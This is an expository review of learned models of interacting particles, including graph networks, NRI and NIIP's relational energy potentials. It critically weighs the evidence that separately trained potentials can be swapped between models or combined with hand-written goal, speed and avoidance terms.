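# Can learned models of interaction be taken apart and recombined? Evidence from separately trained neural components

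## Learned models of interaction and three tests of their parts

An interaction model predicts how several objects move by computing how they affect one another. The objects can be planets, charged particles, atoms, neurons or basketball players. Traditionally, a physicist writes down the force between each pair of objects, and a computer steps the resulting equations forward in time. A learned interaction model uses recordings of motion instead of a force supplied by a person. Training adjusts a neural network until its predictions agree with the recorded motion.

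Force laws written by hand come in separate parts. An engineer can reuse the formula for a spring in a new simulation and add gravity without changing the formula. A learned model might not have such parts, because training scores only its predictions. In *Inferring Relational Potentials in Interacting Systems*, Comas Massagué, Du and colleagues (2023) claimed that their system, NIIP, does have parts that can be moved between models trained on different data and combined with handwritten formulas. Researchers call parts disentangled when each carries one factor, so that changing one doesn't affect what the others do, and composable when they behave correctly in a combination that training never included.

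### How a graph network predicts motion

Many learned interaction models are graph networks, which treat each object as a node and each interacting pair as an edge. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), which sets out a general framework for them, explains the computation with rubber balls joined by springs. For every ordered pair of connected balls, a pair function takes the states of the two balls and the properties of the spring, and returns a vector called the message. The message plays the part of the force. The network sums the messages arriving at each ball, and a node function turns that sum, together with the ball's present state, into a new position and velocity:

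$$m_{ij} = f_{\text{pair}}(x_i, x_j, s_{ij}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = f_{\text{node}}\Big(x_i, \sum_j m_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of ball $i$ and $s_{ij}$ describes the spring between balls $i$ and $j$. The model applies the same two functions, usually small neural networks, to every pair and every ball, so once trained it can run on five balls or fifty without changes. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) compares this with the textbook update for bodies under gravity, where the pulls of all the other bodies add up to change a body's velocity. In this comparison, a graph network layer amounts to a learnable force law plus a one-step integrator.

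Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, had already built a network of this form and trained it on simulated gravitating bodies, bouncing balls, and strings of masses joined by springs. For six gravitating bodies, its mean squared error in predicting the next velocity was 0.25, compared with 82 for assuming constant velocity and 76 for the same network without its pair function. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on the messages. Each message was a list of 50 numbers, while the velocity to be predicted, which lies in a plane, has two, so the messages were not forces in any obvious sense.

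### From given relations to inferred ones

An interaction network needs a list of relations as input, including the stiffness of each spring. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model, NRI, that doesn't need this list. Its encoder uses the recorded trajectories to assign each ordered pair of objects one of a few discrete types. Its decoder then predicts the motion with a graph network that has a separate pair function for each type. The encoder and decoder train together on the motion, without type labels, in the hope that one type will come to correspond to "joined by a spring" and another to "not joined".

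Training has to encourage that outcome, because objects move in nearly straight lines over one short time step, and a decoder can ignore the types and lose very little accuracy. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps in a row, over which ignoring the interactions leads to larger errors. The separate pair functions also make the type harder to ignore.

With five simulated objects, NRI recovered 99.9% of the true spring relations and 82.1% of the relations between charges, where the two types are attraction and repulsion. With ten objects the figures were 98.4% and 70.8%. (The type numbers are arbitrary, so the experimenters matched them to the true types in whichever order scored best.) Although almost a fifth of its labels for five charges were wrong, NRI's one-step prediction error was 0.00105, against 0.00104 for a model that received the true relations. The gap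 became substantial only over longer predictions, reaching 0.00706 against 0.00571 after twenty steps. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant charges barely affect each other, so a wrong label on such a pair has little effect on the predictions.

When several forces can act on the same pair of particles, NRI needs a type for every combination, so three forces that are each present or absent require eight types. Webb, Day and colleagues (2019), in *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems*, instead gave each force its own layer of the graph and added the messages from the layers. With springs and charges acting on the same particles, this version identified the full combination for 94.0% of pairs, compared with 89.1% for NRI. Adding a third force, a second kind of spring, lowered its accuracy to 63.3%. Webb and colleagues also found that the encoder sometimes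 used the types to store a compressed copy of the trajectory, which helped reconstruct the trajectory but did not describe the forces. They fixed this by showing the encoder the first half of each recording and making the decoder predict the second.

Later methods have improved on these scores. One of them, modular meta-learning, reaches 88.4% on the five-charge task, according to *Neural Relational Inference with Efficient Message Passing Mechanisms* (2021). More recent work has moved to harder settings. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026), for example, studies recordings from which whole objects are missing. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still share the older worry, and argue in *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* that flexible neural networks fit the data using connections that do not exist. They build both the pair function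 and the node function from a small number of explicit formula terms, which makes the functions less able to compensate for a false connection.

### Energy functions, and why adding them adds forces

Some interaction models replace the message with an energy. An energy function gives one number to a state or a trajectory, and the number is low where the state or trajectory fits what the model has learned. When the function belongs to one pair of objects it is a relational potential. In mechanics the force is the downhill slope of the potential energy, $F = -dE/dr$ for two objects at distance $r$. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so whoever adds two energies adds the two forces as well:

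$$-\frac{d}{dr}\big(E_1 + E_2\big) = F_1 + F_2$$

When an energy is defined over a whole trajectory, its slope gives a correction to a proposed path and can't be read directly as a physical force. A computer starts from a random path and repeatedly shifts it downhill, often with a little noise, until the path has low energy. The corrections from several energies add just as forces do.

Adding energies also has a meaning in probability. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats an energy as a way of writing a probability, with $p(x)$ proportional to $\exp(-E(x))$, so adding energies multiplies the probabilities. The product favours states that are likely under both energies, or a compromise if there are no such states. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a small demonstration with two energies trained on separate sets of points in the plane. Each set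 was clustered around four centres, and the two sets had no centre in common. When the energies were added without retraining, samples from the sum fell on a ring between the two sets of centres.

### A worked example: one spring and one repulsion

Suppose two particles on a line are a distance $r = 1.5$ apart. A spring of stiffness 2 and rest length 1 joins them, and they also repel each other with a force of $0.9/r^2$.

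| | Energy | Energy at 1.5 | Force at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | $(r-1)^2$ | 0.25 | pull of 1.0 |
| Repulsion | $0.9/r$ | 0.60 | push of 0.4 |
| Both | $(r-1)^2 + 0.9/r$ | 0.85 | net pull of 0.6 |

If a graph network had learned this system perfectly, its messages would carry the net pull of 0.6. For particles of mass 1 and a time step of 0.1, the node function would then change each particle's velocity by 0.06 towards the other. With some friction, the particles would come to rest about 1.28 apart, where the pull and push cancel. They would settle 1 apart if only the spring acted on them, and would move apart without limit if only the repulsion did.

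Suppose one model is trained only on pairs with springs and another only on pairs that repel. Reading the spring model means recovering the law $2(r-1)$ from it. An experimenter can feed its pair function the distances 1, 1.5 and 2 and check that the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, up to a fixed scale, or can use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces the outputs. A model trained on pairs with both forces is harder to read. At distance 1.5, the motion in its training data reflects only the net pull of 0.6, which a reader has to separate into the spring's pull of 1.0 and the repulsion of 0.4.

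A swap replaces a component of one trained model with a component of another, without retraining. If the spring component replaces the repulsion component in the second model, the push of 0.4 should become a pull of 1.0. The swap can fail even when both models predict perfectly, because separately trained models may use different units for their messages. If the second model's node function doubles its incoming messages, a correct spring message produces a pull of 2.0.

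Extending by hand means adding a formula to a trained model at test time. For example, someone could add the energy $0.9/r$ to the spring model, and the net pull at 1.5 should then be 0.6. Dai and Du point out that separately trained energies share no common scale, so the user has to choose a weight for each one. For example, the spring energies $(r-1)^2$ and $2(r-1)^2$ are both lowest at a distance of 1, so a model that only has to find the resting position can learn either. With the repulsion added, the pair rests about 1.28 apart under the first energy and about 1.17 apart under the second.

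### Three tests and three grades of evidence

The three tests of a model's parts are reading, swapping and extending by hand. Experimenters can apply each test more or less strictly. The table shows three grades of strictness for the two particles, from weakest on the left to strongest on the right.

| Test | The result looks plausible | It matches a known ground truth | It matches a model trained on the combined system |
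|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The recovered force grows as the spring stretches | The recovered law is $2(r-1)$ | Used in place of the network, the law predicts pairs with both forces as well as a model trained on such pairs |
| Swapping | The pair draws together where it used to fly apart | The pull at 1.5 is 1.0 | A model trained on scenes that mix springs and repulsion predicts no better |
| Extending by hand | The pair settles further apart than before | The net pull at 1.5 is 0.6 | A model trained on pairs with both forces predicts no better |

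Plausibility is weak evidence because wrong forces often look right. A net pull of 0.8 also draws the particles together, and few observers could tell it from 0.6 by eye. Battaglia and colleagues ran their model for thousands of steps on its own outputs, a procedure called a rollout. They found that the resulting videos were usually "visually indistinguishable" from the true simulation, although the two could end up in very different states. They acknowledged this divergence, which is hardly a fault for chaotic systems, but it shows how little a convincing video establishes. Comas Massagué and colleagues likewise judged their recombined trajectories "semantically plausible".

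Because they knew the ground truth, Kipf and colleagues could tell that their charge model had wrong labels, even though its short-term predictions gave almost no sign of it. But the ground truth is usually available only in simulation, and there is no set threshold for how small an error measured against it should be. When Battaglia and colleagues tested a model on twelve gravitating bodies after training it on six, its error was 7.8. That is far below the 166 from assuming constant velocity, but a model trained on twelve bodies from the start reached 5.2, so the transfer made predictions less accurate. On three bodies the order reversed, with 0.052 for the transferred model and 0.21 for the one trained on three. A model trained directly on the target system shows what is attainable there. For joined parts, it also separates the error caused by joining them from the ordinary error of learning.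 This comparison therefore ranks highest here, even though the directly trained model is itself only learned and must be scored against true data.

### Parts trained apart and parts trained together

Battaglia and colleagues applied a whole model to a new arrangement of objects, keeping together the pair function and node function that had been trained jointly. The separate force layers of Webb and colleagues were also trained together, and they fed a shared node function. Rearranging such parts does test composability, but less strictly than joining separately trained parts, because parts trained together already have compatible units and a settled division of roles. Dai and Du similarly distinguish a product of experts, whose members are trained jointly to model one distribution, from a composition of separately trained models.

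Separate training is appealing mostly because it requires data on fewer cases. If ten factors can each take three values, there are 59,049 combinations, and a single model needs training data from enough of them to cover the rest. Separate components need to cover only the 30 individual values. According to Dai and Du, combining energies that represent probabilities gives the correct result if the conditions being combined are independent of one another given the state, and if each component is accurate in the region where the combination assigns most of the probability. The second requirement is easy to violate. The spring and the repulsion together hold the particles about 1.28 apart, but a pair with only the repulsion flies apart and may spend very little of its recorded time near that distance. A model trained on repulsion-only pairs can then score well on every test recording of such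 pairs and still be inaccurate at the distance where the combined system comes to rest.

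## Swapping spring and charge potentials between two trained models

Comas Massagué and colleagues named their system Neural Interaction Inference with Potentials, or NIIP. In their most ambitious test, they combined two models in a single scene, one trained only on particles connected by springs and the other only on electric charges. The spring model supplied the interactions between selected particles, and the charge model supplied the rest. The test's value as evidence depends on what NIIP's potentials contain.

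### From a recording to energy functions

NIIP's encoder, borrowed from Kipf and colleagues, is a graph network that condenses observed motion over time. It gives each ordered pair of particles one or more latent vectors, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, whereas NRI chooses a type for each pair. Five particles form 20 ordered pairs, so with two latent vectors per pair the encoder produces 40 vectors. A latent vector can record an interaction's strength as well as its type, but it can also hold information unrelated to the interaction.

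Each latent vector $z_{ij}$ defines an energy function $E(x; z_{ij})$, where $x$ is a whole trajectory. One network computes the energies for all pairs, and each pair's latent vector rescales and shifts the network's internal features for that pair. A component of NIIP is therefore a latent vector and the network trained to interpret it. A vector from the spring model would have no meaning in the charge model's network, so a swap requires running both models side by side.

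Comas Massagué and colleagues define the total energy as a sum over pairs, but to save computation, their network first adds up the features of all the pairs that meet at a particle and then passes this sum through further layers to get an energy for the particle. These layers are nonlinear, so the energies of pairs that share a particle don't add. If the layers squared their input, for example, two pairs contributing 1 and 2 would have energies of 1 and 4 on their own but 9 together. To evaluate a single pair, the researchers mask out the contributions of all the others.

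### Moving a random path downhill

NIIP generates motion by the usual downhill procedure for trajectory energies, keeping the known starting state fixed and taking only a small number of steps:

$$x^{m} = x^{m-1} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla_x \sum_{i \neq j} E\big(x^{m-1}; z_{ij}\big)$$

Here $m$ counts the steps and $\lambda$ is the step size. With several latent vectors per pair, the sum runs over those too. Comas Massagué and colleagues set the noise at each step to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the energy functions together to reduce the squared difference between the final path and the recorded one. Two further loss terms, each with a weight of 0.0001, stabilise the energies. One lowers the energy of recorded trajectories relative to generated ones, and the other discourages large energy values.

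The resulting energy is a score for trajectories, not the potential energy of physics. The spring in the worked example has potential energy $(r-1)^2$, which varies between 0 and 0.25 as the two particles swing between distances of 0.5 and 1.5. NIIP's energy is one number for the whole swing, and it should be low if the motion follows the spring law. If the particles instead remained motionless at a distance of 1.5, their potential energy would stay at 0.25, but NIIP's energy should be high, because a stretched spring would have pulled them together. Plotting NIIP's energy against distance would therefore not recover the spring law.

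Varying the number of downhill steps gives some evidence that the correct path lies near a low point of the total energy. A model trained on charges with six downhill steps had an error of 0.0033 when predicting ten time steps ahead. Stopping after three downhill steps raised the error to 0.0116, while continuing to twenty raised it only to 0.0036, so the path had nearly settled by six steps, in about the right place. However, this evidence concerns only the total energy, and many ways of dividing that total among pairs would produce the same path. If training moved a term from one pair's energy to another's, the reconstruction would not change, but swapping either pair's energy would give wrong results.

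### Joining the two models

Suppose two of the five particles in a charge scene should interact as if they were in a spring scene. The charge model encodes the charge recording, and the spring model encodes a spring recording. The experimenters keep the starting state of the charge scene and begin with a random path. At each step, they add the slope of the spring model's energy for the two ordered pairs linking the selected particles to the slope of the charge model's energy for the other 18 pairs, and use the sum to adjust the path. They don't retrain either model.

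Comas Massagué and colleagues changed both the model and its training to make this work better. During training, they randomly divided the pairs in each scene into two groups and gave each group its own energy function, masking out the other group. Together, the two functions had to reconstruct the recording. This helps prepare them for a swap, in which two energy functions also divide the pairs between them. But in training both functions belonged to the same model and learned from the same data, so they could develop a common scale and a way of splitting the work that a function from another model would not share.

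For the swap models, the researchers also gave each energy function an unconditional branch, which scores motion without a latent vector. This branch covers the pairs whose interaction comes from the other energy function. The charge model therefore still has some influence on the two selected particles in the joined scene, even though the spring model supplies their interaction. This is harmless if the branch has learned only that paths are smooth and continue from the starting state, but if it has learned something typical of charges, the swapped pair follows a blend of the two laws. Generating paths from the unconditional branch alone would be a simple way to check what it has learned.

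The swap models used latent vectors of 8 numbers, compared with 64 in the forecasting experiments. Smaller vectors leave less room for irrelevant information, but the limit is not very tight. With one vector per pair, 20 pairs still have 160 numbers to describe the motion of five particles, and smooth motion in a plane compresses well. The downhill procedure took six steps of size 16, whereas the forecasting models used a step size of 0.4. Both swap models had to get from noise to a finished path in the same six steps, so their energies probably had slopes of broadly similar size. This gives the energies a loose common scale, but only when summed over all pairs.

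Typical speeds in the spring and charge simulations diverge over time, so training also used randomly chosen starting points. The encoder received rotated and normalised versions of the motion, which should make it harder for it to store the exact path. The models also had to predict ten time steps beyond the thirty they had observed, because the researchers found that prediction helped the potentials form properly. They describe these additions as helpful for "better-looking results" but not strictly necessary.

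### Pictures as evidence

The evidence for the swap is a set of pictures, each showing a spring scene, a charge scene and their recombination. Comas Massagué and colleagues judged the recombined paths by eye and gave no error figures for the swapped pair, the particles around it or the whole scene. This is the weakest of the three grades of evidence.

Several features of the set-up also make it easier to get plausible-looking trajectories. The swap data used an interaction strength of 0.1 for springs and 0.5 for charges, compared with 5 and 1 in the forecasting tests. The recordings were sampled twice as often, so forty time steps covered the same simulated time as twenty steps of the forecasting data. Weak forces acting for a short time bend a path only slightly, and a gently curved path is plausible under either law. The researchers drew the paths by adding up predicted velocities from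 a fixed starting point, which they note elsewhere in the paper makes trajectories look smoother.

The same researchers could have tested the swap numerically, since they had simulated scenes that mix springs and charges, but they used these scenes only to test whether a model could detect unfamiliar interactions. The mixed data would not have matched the swap exactly, because the simulator assigned a force type to each particle rather than to each pair. A particle of the spring type feels only spring forces, even from a neighbour that feels only electric ones. These forces need not be equal and opposite, so the mixed scenes do not follow ordinary mechanics. To test the swap exactly, the simulator would have to assign the spring to one pair and electric forces to the others.

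With that change, the experimenters could have started the simulator and the joined models from the same state and measured the distance between the two paths. The unmodified charge model would have been a useful control, because if it came just as close to the simulated path, the swap would not have improved the prediction. They would also have needed to check that a spring connected the donor pair, since only about half the pairs in the spring data have one. Transferring the interaction of an unconnected pair should only remove the electric force.

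It was also feasible to make the strictest comparison, which is with a model trained directly on scenes that contain both forces. Webb and colleagues had already trained their layered version of NRI on such scenes, and it correctly identified the spring relation for 98.0% of pairs and the charge relation for 95.8%. Training a similar model on pair-by-pair mixtures would have shown how much accuracy is lost by swapping potentials instead of training on mixed data.

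### Unfamiliar neighbours raise a particle's energy

The mixed scenes provide indirect evidence about whether the potentials are independent. Comas Massagué and colleagues trained NIIP on springs alone, then calculated the energy of each particle in 1,000 test scenes. They expected particles subject to forces absent from training to have higher energies.

| Scene | Particles scored | Mean energy |
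|---|---|---|
| Springs only | All | 0.0051 |
| Charges only | All | 0.18 |
| Mixed | Those feeling spring forces | 0.091 |
| Mixed | Those feeling electric forces | 0.19 |

In the mixed scenes, particles subject to electric forces had about twice the energy of those subject to spring forces. The researchers took this as a sign that the potentials capture the right behaviour, and the method clearly works to some degree as a detector. But the spring particles in mixed scenes follow exactly the law that the model was trained on. If each potential measured only whether a pair follows that law, their energy would have stayed near 0.0051, but it rose about 18-fold.

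The ratio looks especially large because the training terms push the energy of familiar motion close to zero. In absolute terms, the energy of the spring particles moved a little under half of the way from that of pure springs to that of the charge-driven particles beside them. That is still far too much for a measure that should not depend on other interactions.

NIIP's architecture suggests two ways neighbours could have this effect. A particle's energy comes from the combined features of all its pairs, including pairs whose other member moves in an unfamiliar way. The encoder also passes messages across the whole scene before producing the latent vectors, so one strange particle can alter the vector of a pair it does not belong to. In either case, a potential taken from one scene depends partly on the other particles in that scene.

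The numbers do not rule out a more innocent explanation. Spring particles in a mixed scene have neighbours that follow electric forces, so they encounter distances and speeds that are rare in pure spring scenes. A network can give high energies to rare states even if its potentials are otherwise independent. An experimenter could separate the explanations by moving one particle of a pure spring scene along an arbitrary path. All the remaining forces would be springs, and any rise in the energy of pairs that exclude the driven particle would have to come through the rest of the scene. Whatever the cause of the rise, though, a swap also places a potential among unfamiliar neighbours, so swapping requires potentials that tolerate this.

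Comas Massagué and colleagues also trained NIIP on the ten players in recordings of NBA games and then replaced one player with the ball. The ball's mean energy was 0.32, compared with 0.059 for the players. A classifier with a single adjustable threshold detected the ball 70.1% of the time. They attribute the misses to the ball moving like a player when a player carries it. Similarly, charges that are far apart can look like spring-scene particles with no spring between them. The energy measures how unusual the motion is, and two different laws can produce motion that looks the same.

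### Pair types in the latent vectors

Comas Massagué and colleagues also checked more directly whether the latent vectors contain the type of each interaction. They used the true labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The probe separated connected from unconnected pairs in the spring data with 99.9% accuracy, and attraction from repulsion in the charge data with 69.4% accuracy. The corresponding figures for a comparison network, an LSTM that processes all the particles jointly, were 99.3% and 58.9%.

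Attraction and repulsion are equally common in the standard charge data, according to *Neural Relational Inference with Efficient Message Passing Mechanisms*, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers suggest that distant charges leave too little evidence of their type. This is surely part of the reason for the 69.4% score, but distance alone doesn't seem to explain it, because NRI faces the same difficulty and still recovered 82.1% of the charge relations without labels. The comparison is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from separately generated data and different procedures.

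Wrong types for distant pairs do little harm to forecasts, but they can make a swap fail. If the latent vector of a distant pair is reused for two particles that start close together, whether they attract or repel matters much more, and the vector may not encode which. The probe might also miss information that the energy network can use, because the probe can only use weighted sums.

The near-perfect spring result shows that the vector contains the type, but does not rule out that it contains other information. The probe also used the forecasting models, whose vectors have 64 numbers. No comparable figure exists for the 8-number vectors used in the swap.

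### Better forecasts than NRI

NIIP forecasts well. Comas Massagué and colleagues compared it with NRI on springs, charges, basketball players and twelve solar system bodies, whose masses were not given to the models. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths, which are comparable only within a row because the data differ in scale.

| Data | NIIP, 1 step | NRI, 1 step | NIIP, 20 steps | NRI, 20 steps |
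|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.20 | 0.58 | 2.7 | 29 |
| Charges | 938 | 1,470 | 5,970 | 6,650 |
| Basketball | 31.5 | 3.6 | 2,370 | 2,740 |
| Solar system | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

After twenty steps, NIIP's error was lower than NRI's on all four datasets, by a margin that ranged from more than tenfold on springs to about 10% on charges. After one step, NRI did slightly better on the solar system and almost nine times better on basketball. NIIP may compare better over longer periods because it predicts the whole future path at once, while NRI feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

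The downhill procedure contributes to the accuracy. When the researchers kept the latent vectors but replaced the energies with a graph network that outputs the path in one pass, the twenty-step error on charges rose to 10,500 millionths. NIIP also stayed fairly accurate when the number of particles changed. A model trained on five charges had a twenty-step error of 6,540 millionths on five, 6,740 on three and 10,100 on seven.

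Forecasting accuracy, however, hardly depends on whether training randomly divides the pairs between two energy functions, the feature of training that matters most for swaps. In an experiment with smaller networks, the twenty-step error on charges was 7,020 millionths with this division and 7,090 millionths without it, a difference of about 1%. The forecasts would look nearly the same whether the division made the potentials much easier to exchange or had no effect on them, so measuring its effect requires scoring the swaps themselves.

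### Trajectory shape in the potentials

Comas Massagué and colleagues introduce NIIP's potentials as disentangled and composable, but they write in their discussion of limitations that the potentials were "not necessarily cleanly disentangled". Recombining two scenes that differed greatly sometimes produced the wrong interaction. Potentials also sometimes assigned high energy to particles that were interacting correctly.

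Their explanation is that the latent vectors store unwanted information about the recording, such as the shape of the trajectories. This is very plausible because the swap models had to reconstruct thirty time steps that the encoder had already observed, and a compressed copy of the path helps greatly with that. Webb and colleagues had found the same problem in NRI and reported that it worsened as the latent space grew. NIIP's forecasting models use a remedy similar to theirs, training only on motion that the encoder has not seen, but the swap models trained mostly on reconstruction.

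Predicting the future also leaves some trajectory information in the latent vector, because details of the earlier motion help predict the later motion. Suppose the vector encodes both that two particles are joined by a spring and that they are moving to the upper left. Both facts improve the forecast for the original scene, but after a swap, the information about direction would push the particles to the upper left regardless of where they were heading. The researchers proposed that future work should force the encoder to discard everything about the trajectory except the type of relation.

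They also acknowledge that NIIP assigns energies only to pairs of particles, although many interactions in nature depend on three or more at once. In such a system, the network could spread the combined effect over the pairs in any way that reconstructs the motion. Each pairwise potential would then depend on which other particles were present, so it might no longer be correct in a new scene.

### Later repairs and measured relatives

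No later study seems to have repeated the swap of potentials between a spring model and a charge model and scored the result. Some later studies have worked on the leak of trajectory information, and one has measured how well separate force components work together.

*Disentangled Neural Relational Inference for Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Dax, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends NRI with continuous features for each pair, which can represent quantities such as the stiffness of a spring. The encoder produces new features at every time step. To isolate the lasting properties of an interaction, the model averages some of the features over time and uses the average throughout. This removes momentary details, but it would not be enough to fix NIIP, whose latent vectors already summarise the whole observed period, because one constant vector can still describe the shape of a path. The paper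 also tests training some of the features to match known spring constants, which gives those features a definite meaning but requires the true constants during training.

In September 2026, Dai, Fang and colleagues published a method closer to what NIIP's developers had in mind, in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*. They train a model on pairs of recordings of the same physical system. An encoder condenses the first recording into a vector called the context, and the model has to predict the second recording from that recording's current state and the context. The two recordings start differently and follow different paths, so the shape of the first path helps little with the prediction. Mass, drag and stiffness are the same in both, so storing them in the context does help. The researchers call this component Cross and combine it with a second one, Align,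 which makes the contexts of related recordings similar while keeping the contexts varied overall.

The experimenters tested the contexts by substitution and scored the results against a simulator, which NIIP's developers had not done. The test system was two balls joined by a spring and pushed by outside forces. They kept the trained networks, the starting state and the later pushes fixed, and replaced the context with one from a donor system that had, for example, a different stiffness. They separately varied the stiffness in the simulator, the target, so that they could pair each of five donor values with each of five target values. Across 64 systems, predictions sixteen steps ahead were more accurate when the donor matched the target, and this held for mass, drag and stiffness in each of three trained models. The substituted context therefore changed the predicted motion in the physically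 correct direction.

Cross-prediction was the less important of the two components. Dai and colleagues measured the distance between the contexts of different systems relative to the spread within one system. The ratio was 0.24 with neither component, 0.25 with Cross alone, 2.05 with Align alone and 2.36 with both. Prediction error fell from 0.172 to 0.168 with Cross, to 0.123 with Align and to 0.110 with both. Presumably the current state and the recent pushes are often enough for a decent prediction, so Cross adds little training signal. This suggests that training NIIP's encoder to predict one recording from another might not clean up the latent vectors by itself.

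The choice of recordings also had an unexpected effect in a second environment, where a mechanical finger pushes an object. Dai and colleagues first paired recordings that shared only the object's mass, then recordings that shared both mass and drag. Although mass was shared in both cases, the proportion of its variation that a linear probe could recover fell from 0.53 to 0.07, while the proportion for drag rose from 0.31 to 0.93. Even when trajectory shape doesn't interfere, a property can become hard to recover because another is more useful to the model.

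These substitutions are also easier than NIIP's swap. The donor and recipient use the same trained networks, so their units already match, and the context describes a whole system. Replacing the context amounts to giving a model better or worse information about the scene, not inserting one pair's force law among the laws of another model.

The closest measured counterpart to joining a spring model with a charge model is a control experiment in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026). Their architecture, the vector network, builds new weights for each input from a library of small reusable pieces. For comparison, they built a factorised model with one small network for each of four forces: gravity, a spring, drag, and a sideways force that depends on velocity. Each training scene contained only one force. At test time, the factorised model combined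 its networks' contributions to predict the acceleration of bodies under several forces at once, and Pokel and Grewe scored the predictions against simulation. Accelerations have fixed physical units, so these networks avoid the scale problem that affects separately trained energies.

The factorised model had very low errors for single time steps. Pokel and Grewe then let the models run on their own outputs for 999 steps, or five simulated seconds. After about 200 steps, roughly the one-second length of a training sample, the factorised model's position error began to grow faster than the vector network's. They attribute this to component networks that have memorised the dynamics near their training data and cannot correct for drift away from it. NIIP's swap models were trained on stretches of forty time steps, thirty reconstructed and ten predicted. Pictures of swapped paths of forty steps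 or fewer would not reveal a similar problem, although NIIP generates a path all at once and its errors could build up differently.

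## Adding hand-written goals and no-go areas to a trained model

Besides swapping potentials between models, Comas Massagué and colleagues added hand-written formulas to trained NIIP models at test time. One formula changes how fast objects move, another attracts them to a point, and a third keeps them out of an area. They reported measurements as well as pictures for the last two, but measured only how well the motion satisfied the added formula.

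### Three formulas and their slopes

Each formula scores a whole trajectory, as the learned potentials do. Its slope joins theirs at every downhill step, so the correction to the path now follows

$$\nabla_x \Big( \sum_{i \neq j} E(x; z_{ij}) + P(x) \Big)$$

Here $P$ is the hand-written term. The speed term adds up the speeds of all objects $i$ at all time steps $t$:

$$P_{\text{speed}} = \epsilon\, w \sum_{i,t} \lVert v_i^t \rVert$$

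The researchers fixed a base weight $w$ for each formula and varied the strength $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is positive, the speed term pushes against each object's motion with constant strength, so it slows a slow player by as much as a fast one. A negative $\epsilon$ reverses the push, and the term then has no minimum because its energy keeps falling as speeds rise. Only the learned energies and the small number of downhill steps limit the acceleration.

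The goal term penalises the squared distance between each position $p_i^t$ and a chosen point $g$:

$$P_{\text{goal}} = \epsilon\, w \sum_{i,t} \lVert p_i^t - g \rVert^2$$

The researchers compute positions by adding up the generated velocities from a fixed starting point. Changing an early velocity shifts every later position, so the goal term usually corrects early velocities the most. The generated state of a charged particle also includes its positions. The goal term does not act on these generated positions, so only the learned energies can keep them consistent with the velocities.

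The avoidance term applies only to positions inside the forbidden area $A$:

$$P_{\text{avoid}} = \epsilon\, w \sum_{p_i^t \in A} \big( p_i^t - b_A - C \big)^2$$

Here $b_A$ is the border of the area and $C$ is a small margin. The term pushes a particle to a point just beyond the border, and pushes harder the deeper the particle is inside.

### Obedience in 1,000 charged-particle scenes

The measurements come from twenty-step predictions for 1,000 scenes of charged particles in a box from −1 to 1 in both directions. The goal was the centre of the box, and the forbidden area was its right half. Comas Massagué and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 5 and 10 for the goal term and 1, 50 and 500 for the avoidance term.

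| | Mean squared distance to the goal | Time in the forbidden half |
|---|---|---|
| True motion | 0.753 | 49.6% |
| NRI, nothing added | 0.752 | 49.6% |
| NIIP, nothing added | 0.752 | 49.5% |
| NIIP, weakest term | 0.702 | 48.3% |
| NIIP, middle term | 0.618 | 31.7% |
| NIIP, strongest term | 0.389 | 21.8% |

Both terms work in the intended direction, and stronger terms have a larger effect. With the strongest goal term, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre falls from 0.87 to 0.62. With the strongest avoidance term, particles still spend more than a fifth of the time in the forbidden half. Some of this is unavoidable, because the starting state is fixed and about half of the particles presumably start on the forbidden side.

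However, neither column measures whether the particles still attract and repel one another as charges should. A program that ignored the charges and sent every particle straight to the centre would score better than NIIP on the goal measure. The avoidance measure has another weakness. Three sides of the forbidden area are walls of the box, so if the formula uses the nearest border, it pushes a particle near the right-hand wall through that wall, and the particle is counted as having left the area.

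The choice of weights matters for the same reason. The researchers tried a range of base weights, judged the resulting motion by eye, and used the chosen weight for all examples. They note that extreme weights give unrealistic results, so at some point between the weak and extreme settings, the added term starts to override what the model has learned. That point can't be determined from the published numbers.

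The only evidence for basketball is pictures of forty-step reconstructions of NBA play, with the players slowed down, sped up by two different amounts, or drawn towards a point. The researchers observe that the players follow the new terms while keeping the shapes of their original paths. Because these are reconstructions, the preserved shapes may come from path information stored in the latent vectors, so they do not establish that the players still respond to one another.

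### An added force and an added preference

NIIP's learned energy scores whole trajectories, so adding the goal term favours trajectories that stay near the centre. The term resembles the potential energy of a spring anchored at the centre, which is also proportional to squared distance, but adding it does not simulate particles attached to such a spring.

The two can give very different motion. Suppose a particle starts at rest at a distance of 1 from the centre and nothing else acts on it. A real spring would pull it through the centre and out to the other side, again and again. Its mean squared distance over a full swing would be 0.5 for any stiffness, since a stiffer spring only makes it swing faster. With a preference, a greater weight brings the path closer to the centre, as a simplified case with a single position $y$ makes clear. If the learned energy is $(y-1)^2$ and the added term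 is $w y^2$, the total is lowest at

$$y = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

A weight of 1 moves the particle from 1 to 0.5, and a weight of 9 moves it to 0.1. As with the two spring energies in the worked example, the effect of a given weight depends on the arbitrary scale of the learned energy. NIIP stops after about five downhill steps, usually before reaching the lowest point, so the result also depends on the number and size of the steps.

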